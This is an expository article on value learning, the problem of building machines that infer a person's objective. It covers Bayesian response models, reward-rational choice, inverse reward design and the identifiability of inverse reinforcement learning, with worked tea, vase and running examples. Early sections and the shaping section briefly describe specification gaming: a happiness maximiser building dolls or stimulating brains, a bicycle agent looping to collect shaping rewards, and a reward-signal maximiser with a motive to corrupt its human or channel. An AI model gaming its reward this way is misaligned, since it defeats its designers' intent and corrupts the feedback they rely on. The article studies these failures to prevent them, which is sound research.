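# How a machine can learn its objective from people: information channels and the assumptions behind value-learning theorems

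## Why a machine unsure of its objective needs evidence about it

Value learning is the problem of building a machine that works out what a person wants from evidence, because it has no complete statement of the objective. The evidence may be the person's behaviour, answers to questions, ordinary language, or the decisions the person makes when the machine hands control back. Economists use a similar idea, revealed preference, to infer what people want from what they choose. The formal models have two parties, a human whose objective counts and a machine that has to serve that objective without knowing all of it.

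Much of the field consists of theorems about when a machine can learn its objective from people. Each theorem depends on assumptions about the human, the environment and the rules of interaction, and several guarantees that fail when interaction is unrestricted can be proved under tighter rules. To see why, we first need to know what can count as evidence about an objective.

### The formal setting

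Most of the theorems model the world as a Markov decision process. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines this as having six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a probability distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount rate. For a kitchen robot, the state might record whether the water is hot and what is in the cup. The actions might be to boil water, pour tea, pour coffee or wait, and the transition function might give a 99% chance that the water is hot after the robot tries to boil it. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

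The reward function, the usual formal stand-in for the objective, assigns a number to each step. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. Its value is the total discounted reward it earns on average, and an optimal policy always takes the best action available.

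Designers usually write the reward function themselves. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) credits much of the progress in reinforcement learning, the training of machines by reward, to clean reward functions such as game scores and win-or-loss outcomes. In value learning, the reward function exists, but the machine does not have it. Regret is the value the machine loses compared with an agent that knew the environment and the objective from the start. If a robot serves coffee for ten mornings to someone who wanted tea, and then switches to tea, its regret is the value lost on those ten mornings.

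### Why not write the objective down?

The usual motive for value learning is that hand-written objectives leave things out. In *The Value Learning Problem*, a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares (2015) imagines a superintelligent system tasked with curing cancer without harming the patient. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. Soares argues that an optimiser has no reason to hold steady any quantity left out of its goal, and will often push such quantities to extremes if that raises the score slightly.

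One of his cases is Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal, which Hibbard later withdrew, to train a recogniser of happy faces and voices and then build a machine that brings about as much recognised happiness as possible. The easiest way for the machine to get a high score is to make a vast number of small animatronic dolls. If the designers then require real humans, the machine can drug them, and if they forbid drugs, it can act directly on the brain's pleasure centres. Each patch rules out one method, but the machine still maximises the same faulty quantity.

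These are thought experiments, but Soares also gives a real example. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines, which the researchers' abstract description of the board had not included as a possibility. This is good evidence that optimisers find omissions, but weaker evidence that no one could write an adequate objective. Soares concludes that writing one by hand is "difficult if not impossible", but his conclusion depends on a thesis he assumes without defending, that human values have many parts and that getting one part wrong can destroy nearly all the value.

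A reader of the forum post that announced the report *The Value Learning Problem* asked why one shouldn't specify something simple and measurable, such as life expectancy adjusted for quality of life. People asked which society they would choose to be born into would probably accept it as a guide. Another reader answered with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops tracking its target once people optimise for it. Life expectancy is higher in better places because good things tend to occur together, but a machine that pursued it alone could find many ways of making life longer and worse. Including everything good about life in the "quality" term would avoid this but bring back the original problem. The first reader replied that some measures of a society are better than others, and that one must fit best among those of limited complexity. That is true, and useful for comparing countries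 as they are, but it does not help with a machine powerful enough to reach conditions in which the measure no longer tracks its target.

Direct specification works for chess, where the rules define winning, but becomes doubtful as the objective expands to include more of what a person cares about. That doubt is enough to make the case for value learning. If the designers are not sure that their formula is right, a machine that treats it as certain is more confident than they are, so it makes sense to have the machine assign probabilities to several candidate objectives.

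### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, turned this into a definition. He started from the complaint that a reinforcement learner maximises expected reward, and that this is a different goal from any human one. His value learner has a set of candidate utility functions. A utility function in his sense scores a complete history, meaning everything the machine has done and observed, where a reward function scores single steps. The machine gives each possible action a the score

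score(a) = Σₕ P(h | past, a) × Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h)

and takes the action with the highest one. The inner sum, over candidates U, runs as follows: take one complete history h, look up how good each candidate says it is, and average those figures, weighting each candidate by its probability given everything observed in h. The outer sum then averages over all the histories that might follow, weighting each by how likely it is if the machine takes action a.

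Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to "the human wants tea" and 0.4 to "the human wants coffee". The right drink is worth 10, the wrong one 0, and a tray with both is worth 8 in either case because it makes a mess. The expected value is 6 for tea, 4 for coffee and 8 for the tray, so the machine brings the tray. A machine that acted only on the more likely candidate would pour tea. Pouring tea becomes the best choice only when the probability that the human wants tea rises above 0.8.

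Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* illustrates the same arrangement with an example that LessWrong's *value learning* page relays. Someone writes down a set of values, seals the paper in an envelope, and gives a machine the goal of realising whatever the paper describes. The goal is fixed from the beginning, but the machine doesn't know which values the paper describes, so it has to find out as part of pursuing the goal.

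In the formula, that incentive comes from the term P(U | h). The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains that the machine judges each future by the probabilities that would hold if that future came to pass. An action that brings useful evidence can therefore score well before it has produced anything else. This agrees with the Value of Learning Theorem, a general result that Myrvold (2010) discusses in *Epistemic Values and the Value of Learning*. Under this theorem, learning something cannot have negative expected utility if getting the information does not itself reduce utility. The same term may also give a machine a reason to influence what it will later learn, if it can, a problem that Armstrong (2015) examined in *Motivated Value Selection*.

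Dewey's agent is a definition that nobody could run as it stands. It is comparable to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised reinforcement learner, and researchers are still fixing problems in the foundations of such agents. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wider class of utility functions, which required deciding how to value a complete history when some of the machine's hypotheses predict only its beginning.

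For learning from people, though, the important gap is that the formula takes P(U | h) as an input. Dewey says a machine can learn any initially unknown utility function if its designers supply "an idea of what constitutes evidence about that utility function".

### What makes an observation evidence

A prior is the probability the machine gives to each candidate before an observation, and a posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. Bayes' rule computes the posterior by multiplying each candidate's prior by the probability of the observation if that candidate were true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. If an observation is equally likely under every candidate, the posterior is the same as the prior. For example, knowing the exact temperature outside doesn't help the machine learn whether the human prefers tea, unless it also assumes that the weather and the preference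 are related.

The machine therefore needs a channel and a response model before it can start learning. A channel is a quantity that the machine observes and that, by assumption, depends on the human's objective. A response model gives the probability of each behaviour or answer under each possible objective. Skalse and Abate call it a behavioural model and point out that any method for inferring rewards from behaviour must have one. The simplest response model assumes that people always do what is best for them, but researchers more often allow for noise.

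The third ingredient is the protocol, the rules for who acts, who observes what, and when the machine may consult the human. It determines which observations the machine will get. In the kitchen, the robot might only watch, be free to ask before it pours, or have to pour first and wait for a complaint. The protocol can also change the response model, because someone who knows that the robot is watching may choose a drink partly to teach it.

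### A worked example: tea or coffee

A machine assigns equal probability to a human preferring tea and preferring coffee, and it assumes that people take the drink they prefer 80% of the time. The human then reaches for the tea. The probability of this observation is 0.8 if the human prefers tea and 0.2 if the human prefers coffee. Because the priors are equal, the posterior probability that the human prefers tea is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8.

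The same observation leads to a different posterior under a different assumption about how people choose. If choices have nothing to do with preference, the person was 50% likely to reach for tea whichever drink they preferred, so the posterior probability that they prefer tea stays at 0.5. If people take what they prefer only 20% of the time, perhaps because they are saving the good coffee for guests, that probability falls to 0.2.

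| People take the drink they prefer | Probability of "prefers tea" after one reach for tea | After three reaches | Drink to serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.985 | tea |
| 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | either |
| 20% of the time | 0.2 | 0.015 | coffee |

The same data support three conclusions, and more data of the same kind push the conclusions in the top and bottom rows further apart. The machine also can't settle the matter by checking its predictions, as it could with a wrong belief about the kettle. If a human takes tea on eight mornings out of ten, "prefers tea, follows preference 80% of the time" fits exactly as well as "prefers coffee, follows preference 20% of the time". Armstrong and Mindermann proved a much more general version of this problem in 2018.

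A machine can learn from a perverse human if it knows about the perversity. With the correct response model, one observation raises its chance of serving the right drink from 50% to 80% in both the top and bottom rows, because in the bottom row it serves the opposite of what it saw. If the machine assumes that the human's response indicates the right drink 80% of the time when the true figure is 20%, it serves the right drink only 20% of the time, compared with 50% if it had observed nothing. The Value of Learning Theorem doesn't rule out this loss, because it calculates expected utility using the probabilities the learner already holds.

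Formal work often excludes the two awkward rows by assumption. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), on inferring one player's reward from observed play, excludes a player whose behaviour is completely independent of its reward, "to make the setting learnable", which removes the middle row. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses a common response model in which the probability of a choice grows with its value, at a rate set by a rationality parameter β ≥ 0. If the preferred drink is worth one unit more than the other, β of about 1.39 gives the 80% human and β = 0 gives the 50% one. The 20% human would need a negative β, which the model excludes. These restrictions are sensible for most purposes, but the results of any theorem that relies on them depend heavily on them.

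### Does a model trained on human text already know?

A large language model has read so much of what people have written about what they want and consider proper that it may seem to need no other channel of information. There is strong evidence that it has learned a lot from this reading. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.5 on 555 combinations of behaviour and place, such as laughing at a job interview, which 555 Americans had rated for appropriateness from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average ratings were closer to the actual averages than any single participant's ratings were. In a second study with models from later in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed 98.7% of the participants and GPT-5 97.8%.

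The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the participants gave their own opinions while the models tried to predict the average. Still, the result shows that machines can learn what people approve of.

But the models learned it through the channel of text, and the unstated response model was that what people write reflects what they find acceptable. Where it does so poorly, the estimates go wrong. For example, GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, while the participants rated it 6.43. All the models tested made systematic errors, and these were correlated across models, so asking a second model is a poor check on the first. The averages also describe a population, and the human in the kitchen may differ from it.

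The other gap is between knowing and acting. Strimling and colleagues asked for estimates and got them, but a system that can give such estimates does not necessarily behave appropriately in church. Soares compares this to humans, who know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent. A machine could likewise understand its designers' intentions perfectly and not pursue them. In Dewey's formula, a language model might supply excellent values for P(U | h), but the designers still have to build a machine that uses them to choose its actions. Text does provide a better prior, so the machine needs less evidence from each human it serves.

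### Three kinds of theorem

Identification theorems describe what unlimited data would reveal, given a channel, a response model and a protocol. With the 80% human, the machine can become as certain as one likes about tea or coffee, but with the 50% human its beliefs never change. In richer settings, the data usually identify the reward function only partially. Skalse and Abate note that two different reward functions can have the same optimal policy, in which case no amount of watching an optimal human will tell them apart. At most, a theorem can then show that the data narrow the reward function to a stated set of equivalents.

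Other theorems concern how much data the machine needs. Suppose it must be 99% sure that a tea drinker prefers tea. If people follow their preferences 80% of the time, it must see four more choices of tea than of coffee, which takes about seven observations on average. If they follow them 60% of the time, it needs a lead of twelve, which takes about sixty observations. If they never make a mistake, one observation is enough. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025), the data requirement also falls if the demonstrator is optimal. A stronger assumption about the human reduces the data needed, but the theorem doesn't establish whether the assumption is true.

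Regret theorems bound what the machine loses while it learns, and such bounds can hold even when the machine cannot identify the reward function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a machine that watches someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different genres of film. They assume only that the viewer's own average regret per choice shrinks to zero over time. In the simplest case, where each choice stands alone, the machine can predict that the viewer's favourite is whatever they chose last. If the viewer's total regret after T choices is at most f(T), a machine acting on those predictions loses at most 1 + f(T), so its average loss also shrinks to zero. But every method of estimating the reward function has a total error that grows in proportion to T for some viewer of this kind. Once a viewer settles on thrillers, for example, their choices no longer show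 how much they prefer horror films to comedies. The machine can recommend thrillers without knowing this, but it would need to know it if no thrillers were available.

Knowing the objective does not guarantee low regret. A machine that tries every action to learn the reward function exactly may do damage along the way that it cannot repair, even with what it has learned.

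## The kinds of channel and one formula for them

The kitchen robot in the worked example learned about a preference by watching someone reach for the tea. It could also have learned from an answer to a question, a spoken request, a push on its arm or the mugs people had left by the sink. Each channel requires something different from the human and needs its own response model.

### Four mechanisms

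Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who tries to prove mathematical guarantees about AI systems, listed four basic mechanisms for value learning in 2018.

In formal communication, the human supplies information in a form whose meaning the designers fixed beforehand, so the machine doesn't have to work out what a message means. The human might write out a full utility function, produce a reward signal by hand or score hypothetical situations. A full utility function is as hard to write down as any other complete objective. A hand-produced reward signal is more realistic, but still difficult if it has to reflect everything the human cares about. The signal also becomes wrong if something corrupts the human or the channel that carries it, and a machine that maximises the signal has a reason to corrupt them itself. If the goal lies far in the future, the signal may contain almost nothing useful until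 the machine reaches it. Kosoy therefore thinks formal communication suits limited tasks, such as putting a strawberry on a plate, better than learning a person's values in full.

Informal communication uses natural language, or some other medium whose meaning the machine must learn along with the objective. In demonstration, the human pursues what they want while the machine watches, so nobody has to put the objective into words or numbers. In reverse engineering, the machine receives a complete formal description of a person, such as an uploaded brain, and deduces the person's values from it. Kosoy doubts that this mechanism is realistic, but finds it useful for testing definitions of what an imperfectly rational person values. A single protocol can combine several mechanisms.

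### What a refused bet reveals

Kosoy illustrates the weakness of demonstration with a bet. Someone offers a woman $100 if she beats Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, at chess, but she must pay $100 if she loses. If her chance of winning is 1%, the bet would cost her $98 on average, so she declines.

Her refusal gives a machine that could beat Kasparov little evidence about whether to take such bets on her behalf. She may expect to lose, not want more money, or object to playing chess. A refusal is almost certain in all three cases, so by Bayes' rule the machine's probabilities would hardly change, even after a hundred refusals. People can demonstrate a preference only as far as they are able to satisfy it. This makes it hard to prove that a machine will learn someone's preferences from demonstrations and then satisfy them much better than that person could.

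But the woman could easily say whether she would like $100 that a machine had won for her. Kosoy relates this gap to the one between P and NP in computer science. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. Filling in a very large sudoku may take impractically long, but a computer can check a completed grid in a single pass. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, although nobody has proved it.

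Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, build a research programme on the same gap. They assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. As an example of what this makes possible, they give move 37 from a game played by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. No human would have recommended or demonstrated the move, but anyone who knows the rules can tell who won the game.

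The assumption that judging an answer is easier than finding it is an intuition about many tasks, and Leike and colleagues give an exception. If the machine outputs only "yes" or "no", judging the answer takes as much work as finding it. They suggest having the machine explain its answer too, because checking an explanation is usually easier than thinking of one. Carroll (2018), in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, observes that people can't demonstrate how to control a robot with ten arms or run an economy, but they might still say which of two results they prefer. Such comparisons work only if the examples last long enough to show the consequences that matter and people can understand what they see.

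### Reward-rational choice

One response model can cover channels as different as a demonstration and a push on a robot's arm. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats each piece of behaviour as a choice, even when the human isn't aware of choosing. The method has three parts.

First, the designer states the option set C, which contains everything the human could have done through that channel. Second, a grounding function ψ maps each option to the machine behaviour it stands for. This step is necessary because the reward function in their model scores trajectories, meaning complete sequences of states and actions, and it can't score a sentence or a push directly. Third, the designer assumes that the human is Boltzmann-rational, so the probability of each option is proportional to the exponential of its reward times the rationality parameter β:

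P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in C, so the probabilities add up to 1. If an option stands for several possible trajectories, the formula uses their average reward. As before, β = 0 describes a human who chooses at random.

Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose we know only that someone's choices fall short of the best option by ε on average. Of all the probability distributions with that average, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, which means it adds the least extra information. Each value of ε corresponds to exactly one value of β. This is a good reason to use the formula when nothing else is known about the person, but it is not evidence that people choose this way. Someone who always errs in the same direction, for example,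 does not.

### A comparison in numbers

Suppose the robot can carry the tea straight across a rug or take a longer way round, and it asks the human which route is better. It has two candidate reward functions. If the human minds the robot crossing the rug, the short route is worth 1 and the long route 3. If the human cares only about speed, the short route is worth 3 and the long route 2. The two candidates start with equal probability, and β is 1.

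The human picks the long route. Someone who cares about the rug would do this with probability e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 0.88, and someone who cares only about speed would do it with probability e² / (e² + e³) = 0.27. The posterior probability that the human cares about the rug is therefore 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77. With β = 3 the same choice would raise it to 0.95, and with β = 0 it would stay at 0.5. As β goes to infinity, the choice becomes a hard constraint, and the machine discards every reward function that values the long route less than the short one.

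Both routes end at the table, so the answer is no evidence about whether the human wants the tea to get there. Adding 5 to every reward also wouldn't change any of the probabilities, because they depend only on differences between rewards. This is one reason several reward functions can fit the same answers equally well. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the best-fitting reward function becomes unique if the designer already knows the reward of one reference action.

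### Demonstrations, corrections and the off switch

In a demonstration, the human might carry the tea around the rug. The option set is every trajectory the human could have shown, and each trajectory stands for itself. Some of these trajectories never reach the table, so a demonstration can give evidence about the destination as well as the rug.

A correction is a push on the robot while it moves. The options are all the pushes the human could have given. To interpret a push, the robot smoothly bends its planned path to pass through the position it was pushed to, keeping the start and end fixed. A push away from the rug is therefore evidence against the whole stretch of path near the rug.

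When a person can switch the machine off, the option set is pressing the switch and doing nothing. Doing nothing stands for the trajectory the machine was about to complete, and pressing the switch stands for the trajectory so far, followed by standing still for the remaining time. If the person presses the switch, the machine can treat the press as a comparison between these trajectories and infer that its plan was probably worse than standing still.

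Reward and punishment buttons also need this treatment, even though +1 and −1 already look like rewards. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. They therefore map −1 to the trajectory the human had expected. Even Kosoy's formal communication needs a response model if people don't use the signal with the meaning its designers gave it.

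### When the option set or the mapping is wrong

The human sees both options in a comparison, but in most other channels the machine has to guess what the options were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who picks an expensive, flashy pack of peanuts without seeing a cheaper pack with dull packaging and more peanuts. A machine that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that packaging matters more to the shopper than price or quantity. In the most extreme case, the machine takes the human's choice to be the worst possible under the true reward function, and so moves strongly towards the opposite of what the human wants. Some errors in the option set do much less harm than others, so a designer who is unsure what the options were may be able to favour the less harmful kind of error.

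The mapping can be wrong too. If the machine that can beat Kasparov maps "accept the bet" to winning the game, it will infer from the woman's refusal that she dislikes winning $100. It should map "accept the bet" to the game she would have played herself.

The machine can combine channels by multiplying the probabilities that the formula gives for each observation. This assumes that the observations are independent once the reward function is fixed. But Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who switches the robot off has also decided not to correct it, and that this decision is evidence too. In their tests with simulated humans in grid worlds, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons became better later, for fine-tuning. The simulated humans were programmed to follow the response model. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns from several kinds of feedback with a separate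 response model for each, reports that learning from them jointly remains difficult in practice.

### The state in which people leave their surroundings

People also leave evidence behind without addressing the machine. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe that people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. But the vase is still intact after Alice has spent some time in the room, which would be surprising if she didn't care about it.

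To use this evidence, the machine considers every past that could have led to the present state s₀ and adds up their probabilities under each candidate reward function:

P(s₀ | r) = Σ P(past | r)

Suppose that Alice would break this vase on any given day with probability 0.1 if she were indifferent to vases, and never if she cared about them. If she were indifferent, the vase would survive 10 days with probability 0.35. Starting from equal priors, if the vase is intact after 10 days, the probability that she cares is 1 / (1 + 0.35) = 0.74. If it is intact after 50 days, the probability is over 0.99. But if the vase stands in a corner where Alice never walks, it would survive in either case, so the machine can't learn from its survival whether she cares.

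The tests by Shah and colleagues in small simulated worlds followed this pattern. The machine avoided a vase on Alice's route but broke one far from it. When it didn't know where Alice had started, it avoided the far vase too, because some of the routes it considered went past that vase. The machine learned things to do as well as things to avoid. Shown a basket with two apples and given a written reward of zero for everything, it picked apples.

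These inferences depend on how long the machine thinks Alice has been there. If it assumes too short a period, it remains very uncertain. If it assumes too long a period, it has stronger evidence for protecting the vase but weaker evidence for picking apples, since someone who collected only two in 100 steps can't have wanted them much. The method also needed a known transition function and features of the state that the researchers chose by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced parts of this setup with learned models and reproduced a skill in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, from a single state. That state came from a policy that was optimal for the skill, so the result is only weak evidence that the method would work on rooms that real people have lived in.

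What people are able to do limits this channel as much as it limits demonstration. A roof may leak because the owner can't afford to mend it. People also depend on things they never arranged. Shah and colleagues note that their method would not infer that we want oxygen in the atmosphere, because human effort didn't put it there.

### A written reward function as evidence

Hand-written objectives leave things out, as the first section argued, but a machine can still treat one as evidence of what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a designer tends to write a reward function that leads to good behaviour in the training environment the designer had in mind. In the terms of reward-rational choice, the options are the reward functions the designer could have written, and each stands for the behaviour it would produce there.

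Their designer, also called Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests her reward function on maps of dirt and grass, and never thinks of lava. Because these training maps contain no lava, any reward for lava would have led to the same behaviour on them. So the machine's beliefs about lava stay at the prior, whatever reward her function implies for it.

The machine then has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose a shortcut through lava saves a robot 2 points, and the robot thinks that crossing the lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. Dewey's formula averages over the candidates, which gives 0 for the lava, so the robot takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible reward functions. The shortcut then scores −10 + 2 = −8, so the robot goes around. On test maps with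 5% lava, their robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward function literally.

A robot this cautious avoids anything the designer didn't foresee, even something good like a pot of gold. The authors suggest that the machine should ask the designer about such cases. The method also treats the designer's errors as random, and it can't do well if the prior gives no weight to anything close to the true reward function. Carroll adds that for something like an economy, people may be unable to write a reward function that works even in one training environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's task easier. The designer writes a separate reward function for each environment, and the method treats these functions as independent evidence about the true one.

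### What each channel requires

| Channel | What the human must be able to do | What the machine must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Complete written objective | State precisely everything that matters | The statement is correct and leaves nothing out |
| Hand-produced reward signal | Judge outcomes for as long as the machine needs the signal | What the human measures each reward against, and that nothing corrupts the signal |
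| Comparison | Tell which of two behaviours is better | The human understood both, and how reliably the human picks the better one |
| Demonstration | Do the task nearly as well as possible | What else the human could have done, and how close to the best they came |
| Correction | Notice a fault and push the machine in a better direction | Which pushes were possible, and how each one changes the rest of the path |
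| Switching off | Recognise a bad plan in time and reach the switch | The human foresaw what the machine was about to do |
| Natural language | Put the objective, or part of it, into words | What the words mean, and what else the human might have said |
| State of the surroundings | Have lived or worked there long enough to shape the place | How the environment works, and for how long people have acted in it |
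| Written reward function as evidence | Write one that works in the training environment | Which environment the designer had in mind, and what kinds of error designers make |
| Full description of a person | Supply the description | What it means for an imperfectly rational person to value something |

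## What observed behaviour reveals about a reward function

Even with the correct response model for demonstrations and unlimited time to observe a person, a machine may fail to learn the reward function, because different reward functions can lead to exactly the same behaviour. Researchers call inferring rewards from behaviour "inverse reinforcement learning" because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for the behaviour.

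Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a machine with unlimited observations can learn a person's policy and the environment's transition function. If every state and action keeps recurring, the machine can estimate both with increasing accuracy by counting how often the person takes each action in each state and how often each next state follows. After that, more data of the same kind won't help. The remaining problem is the mathematical one of determining which reward functions would produce this policy in this environment.

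Suppose Ana decides each morning whether to run or rest. To keep the numbers small, assume she is fit the next day if she runs and unfit if she rests, whether or not she was fit before.

### Rewards that make a policy optimal

Assume first that Ana always does what is best for her, and that her rewards depend only on whether she is fit. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives their condition from the definition of an optimal action. Call whatever the person does in each state action 1. Today's reward is the same whatever she does, so action 1 is optimal if no other action leads to better next states on average:

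P₁V ≥ PₐV for every other action a

Here V lists the value of each state if the person keeps to her policy, and Pₐ is the table of transition probabilities under action a. V equals (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where R lists the rewards and I is the identity matrix, so the condition depends on the rewards alone:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Suppose Ana runs every day, and a fit day is worth y to her and an unfit day x. She gets y today if she is fit and x if she is unfit, and she gets y on every later day in either case. The difference in value is y − x, so the condition reduces to y ≥ x. Values of 1 for a fit day and 0 for an unfit day satisfy it, and so do 1,000 and −80.

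They might also both be worth 0. The zero reward function satisfies the inequality in every environment and for every policy, because both sides are then 0. Any behaviour is optimal for someone who is indifferent to everything. Any other constant reward also makes every behaviour optimal.

We can rule out this case by assuming that the person takes every optimal action at least some of the time, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) do in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Ana would then sometimes rest if she were indifferent. She never does, so y is greater than x, but we can't tell whether the difference is 0.001 or 1,000. In general, such a policy reveals only which actions are best in each state. We can choose any value for each state, and any positive shortfall for each inferior action, and find a reward function that fits.

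The machine learns even less if it observes only Ana's daily life. If she starts out fit and always runs, she is never unfit, so the machine never observes what she would do in that state.

Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function that separates the observed policy from the alternatives as widely as possible, which linear programming can find efficiently. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this rule makes a fit day worth 1 and an unfit day −1. It therefore assigns Ana the strongest preference the limits permit, even if she only slightly prefers being fit. The rule avoids the zero reward function, but nothing in her behaviour shows that her preference is that strong.

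### Potential shaping

Designers sometimes add extra rewards to help a machine learn faster. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of balancing a pole on a moving cart. If the only penalty is for a crash, the machine at first has no basis for treating a leaning pole as worse than an upright one. A penalty that grows as the pole leans gives it feedback before a crash.

Extra rewards can also change what the machine ends up doing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a kind that never changes which policies are optimal. The designer chooses a number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state s, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

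γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the kitchen robot starts at the door, moves to the counter and then to the table, and gets 10 for reaching the table. With γ = 0.9, that reward is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the start. Suppose also that the counter has a potential of 5 and the door and table have 0. Moving to the counter then earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and moving on to the table earns 10 − 5 = 5. The total is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, as before. Returning from the counter to the door earns −5, so a trip to the counter and back earns 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.

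The potentials cancel along any route because, after discounting, the amount added on entering a state equals the amount subtracted on leaving it. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the robot's actions can't affect it.

If the designer kept the bonus of 4.5 but dropped the penalty of 5 for leaving the counter, the robot could walk back and forth forever and earn about 23.7, compared with 13.5 for delivering the tea. In practice, a program rewarded for progress while learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect the rewards forever. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known faults like this to extra rewards that did not come from a potential.

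Shaping doesn't change the optimal behaviour, which is useful to a designer but limits what an observer can learn from that behaviour. Someone watching the robot can't tell whether it gets a reward of 10 at the table and nothing on the way, or 4.5 at the counter and 5 at the table.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, may make the wrong policies optimal in some environment. But the observer usually sees a person in just one environment, where many other changes may make no difference. In Ana's case, the machine could add a reward for the run itself without contradicting anything it has seen, because she would still run every day. In a place where running left her unfit, a large enough reward for the run would wrongly make running look better than resting.

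### What noisy choices add

Someone who doesn't always choose the best action can reveal more than someone who does. Cao and colleagues study a person who maximises her rewards plus a bonus for being unpredictable, an arrangement known as entropy regularisation. She takes every action some of the time, with probabilities

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/λ)

The probability of each action follows the exponential formula from reward-rational choice, applied to Q(s,a), the total value, including later bonuses, of taking action a now and continuing as usual. The temperature λ equals 1/β. Because an action's probability changes smoothly with its value, an observer can infer how much better one action is than another from how often each is chosen.

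Cao and colleagues then characterise every reward function f that fits an observed policy. Choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and has v as its value function:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

T(s′|s,a) is the probability of reaching s′ after action a. The machine must already know T, γ and λ. It can then calculate the first term from behaviour, but behaviour doesn't restrict v at all.

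If someone faces the same two options forever, there is only one state, so the function v is a single number that adds the same amount, (1 − γ)v, to both rewards. If they pick the first option with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.27, the first reward exceeds the second by λ × (log 0.73 − log 0.27), or about 0.99λ. With λ = 1, the rewards could be about 1 and 0, 10 and 9, or −4 and −5. With λ = 5, the same probabilities would imply a difference of about 5, so the assumed temperature λ sets the scale.

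With only one state, the missing information does no harm, because adding the same constant to every reward changes no decision. With n states and k actions, the reward function contains n × k numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n numbers undetermined, one value of v for each state.

### Does Ana enjoy running?

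Now suppose that Ana runs on 73% of mornings, whether or not she is fit, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Her rewards may depend on what she does as well as on her state. Let d be how much better a fit day is than an unfit one. By the formula, the run itself must be worth 1 − 0.9d more than resting. If d = 0, she enjoys running and doesn't care about fitness. If d = 3, she dislikes running by 1.7 and does it only to be fit. We can infer from her behaviour that the immediate reward and the discounted future benefit add up to 1, but not how much each contributes.

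The two accounts make different predictions when something else changes:

| Run compared with rest | Fit day compared with unfit day | Ana runs now | If γ were 0.5 | If running worked only half the time | On the last morning before a known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 0 | +1.11 | 73% | 64% | 62% | 50% |
| −1.7 | +3 | 73% | 45% | 41% | 15% |

If Ana runs for fitness, she would run less if she cared less about the future or if a run made her fit only half the time. If she runs for its own sake, neither change would affect how much she runs. A machine that saw her behaviour before and after either change could work out d.

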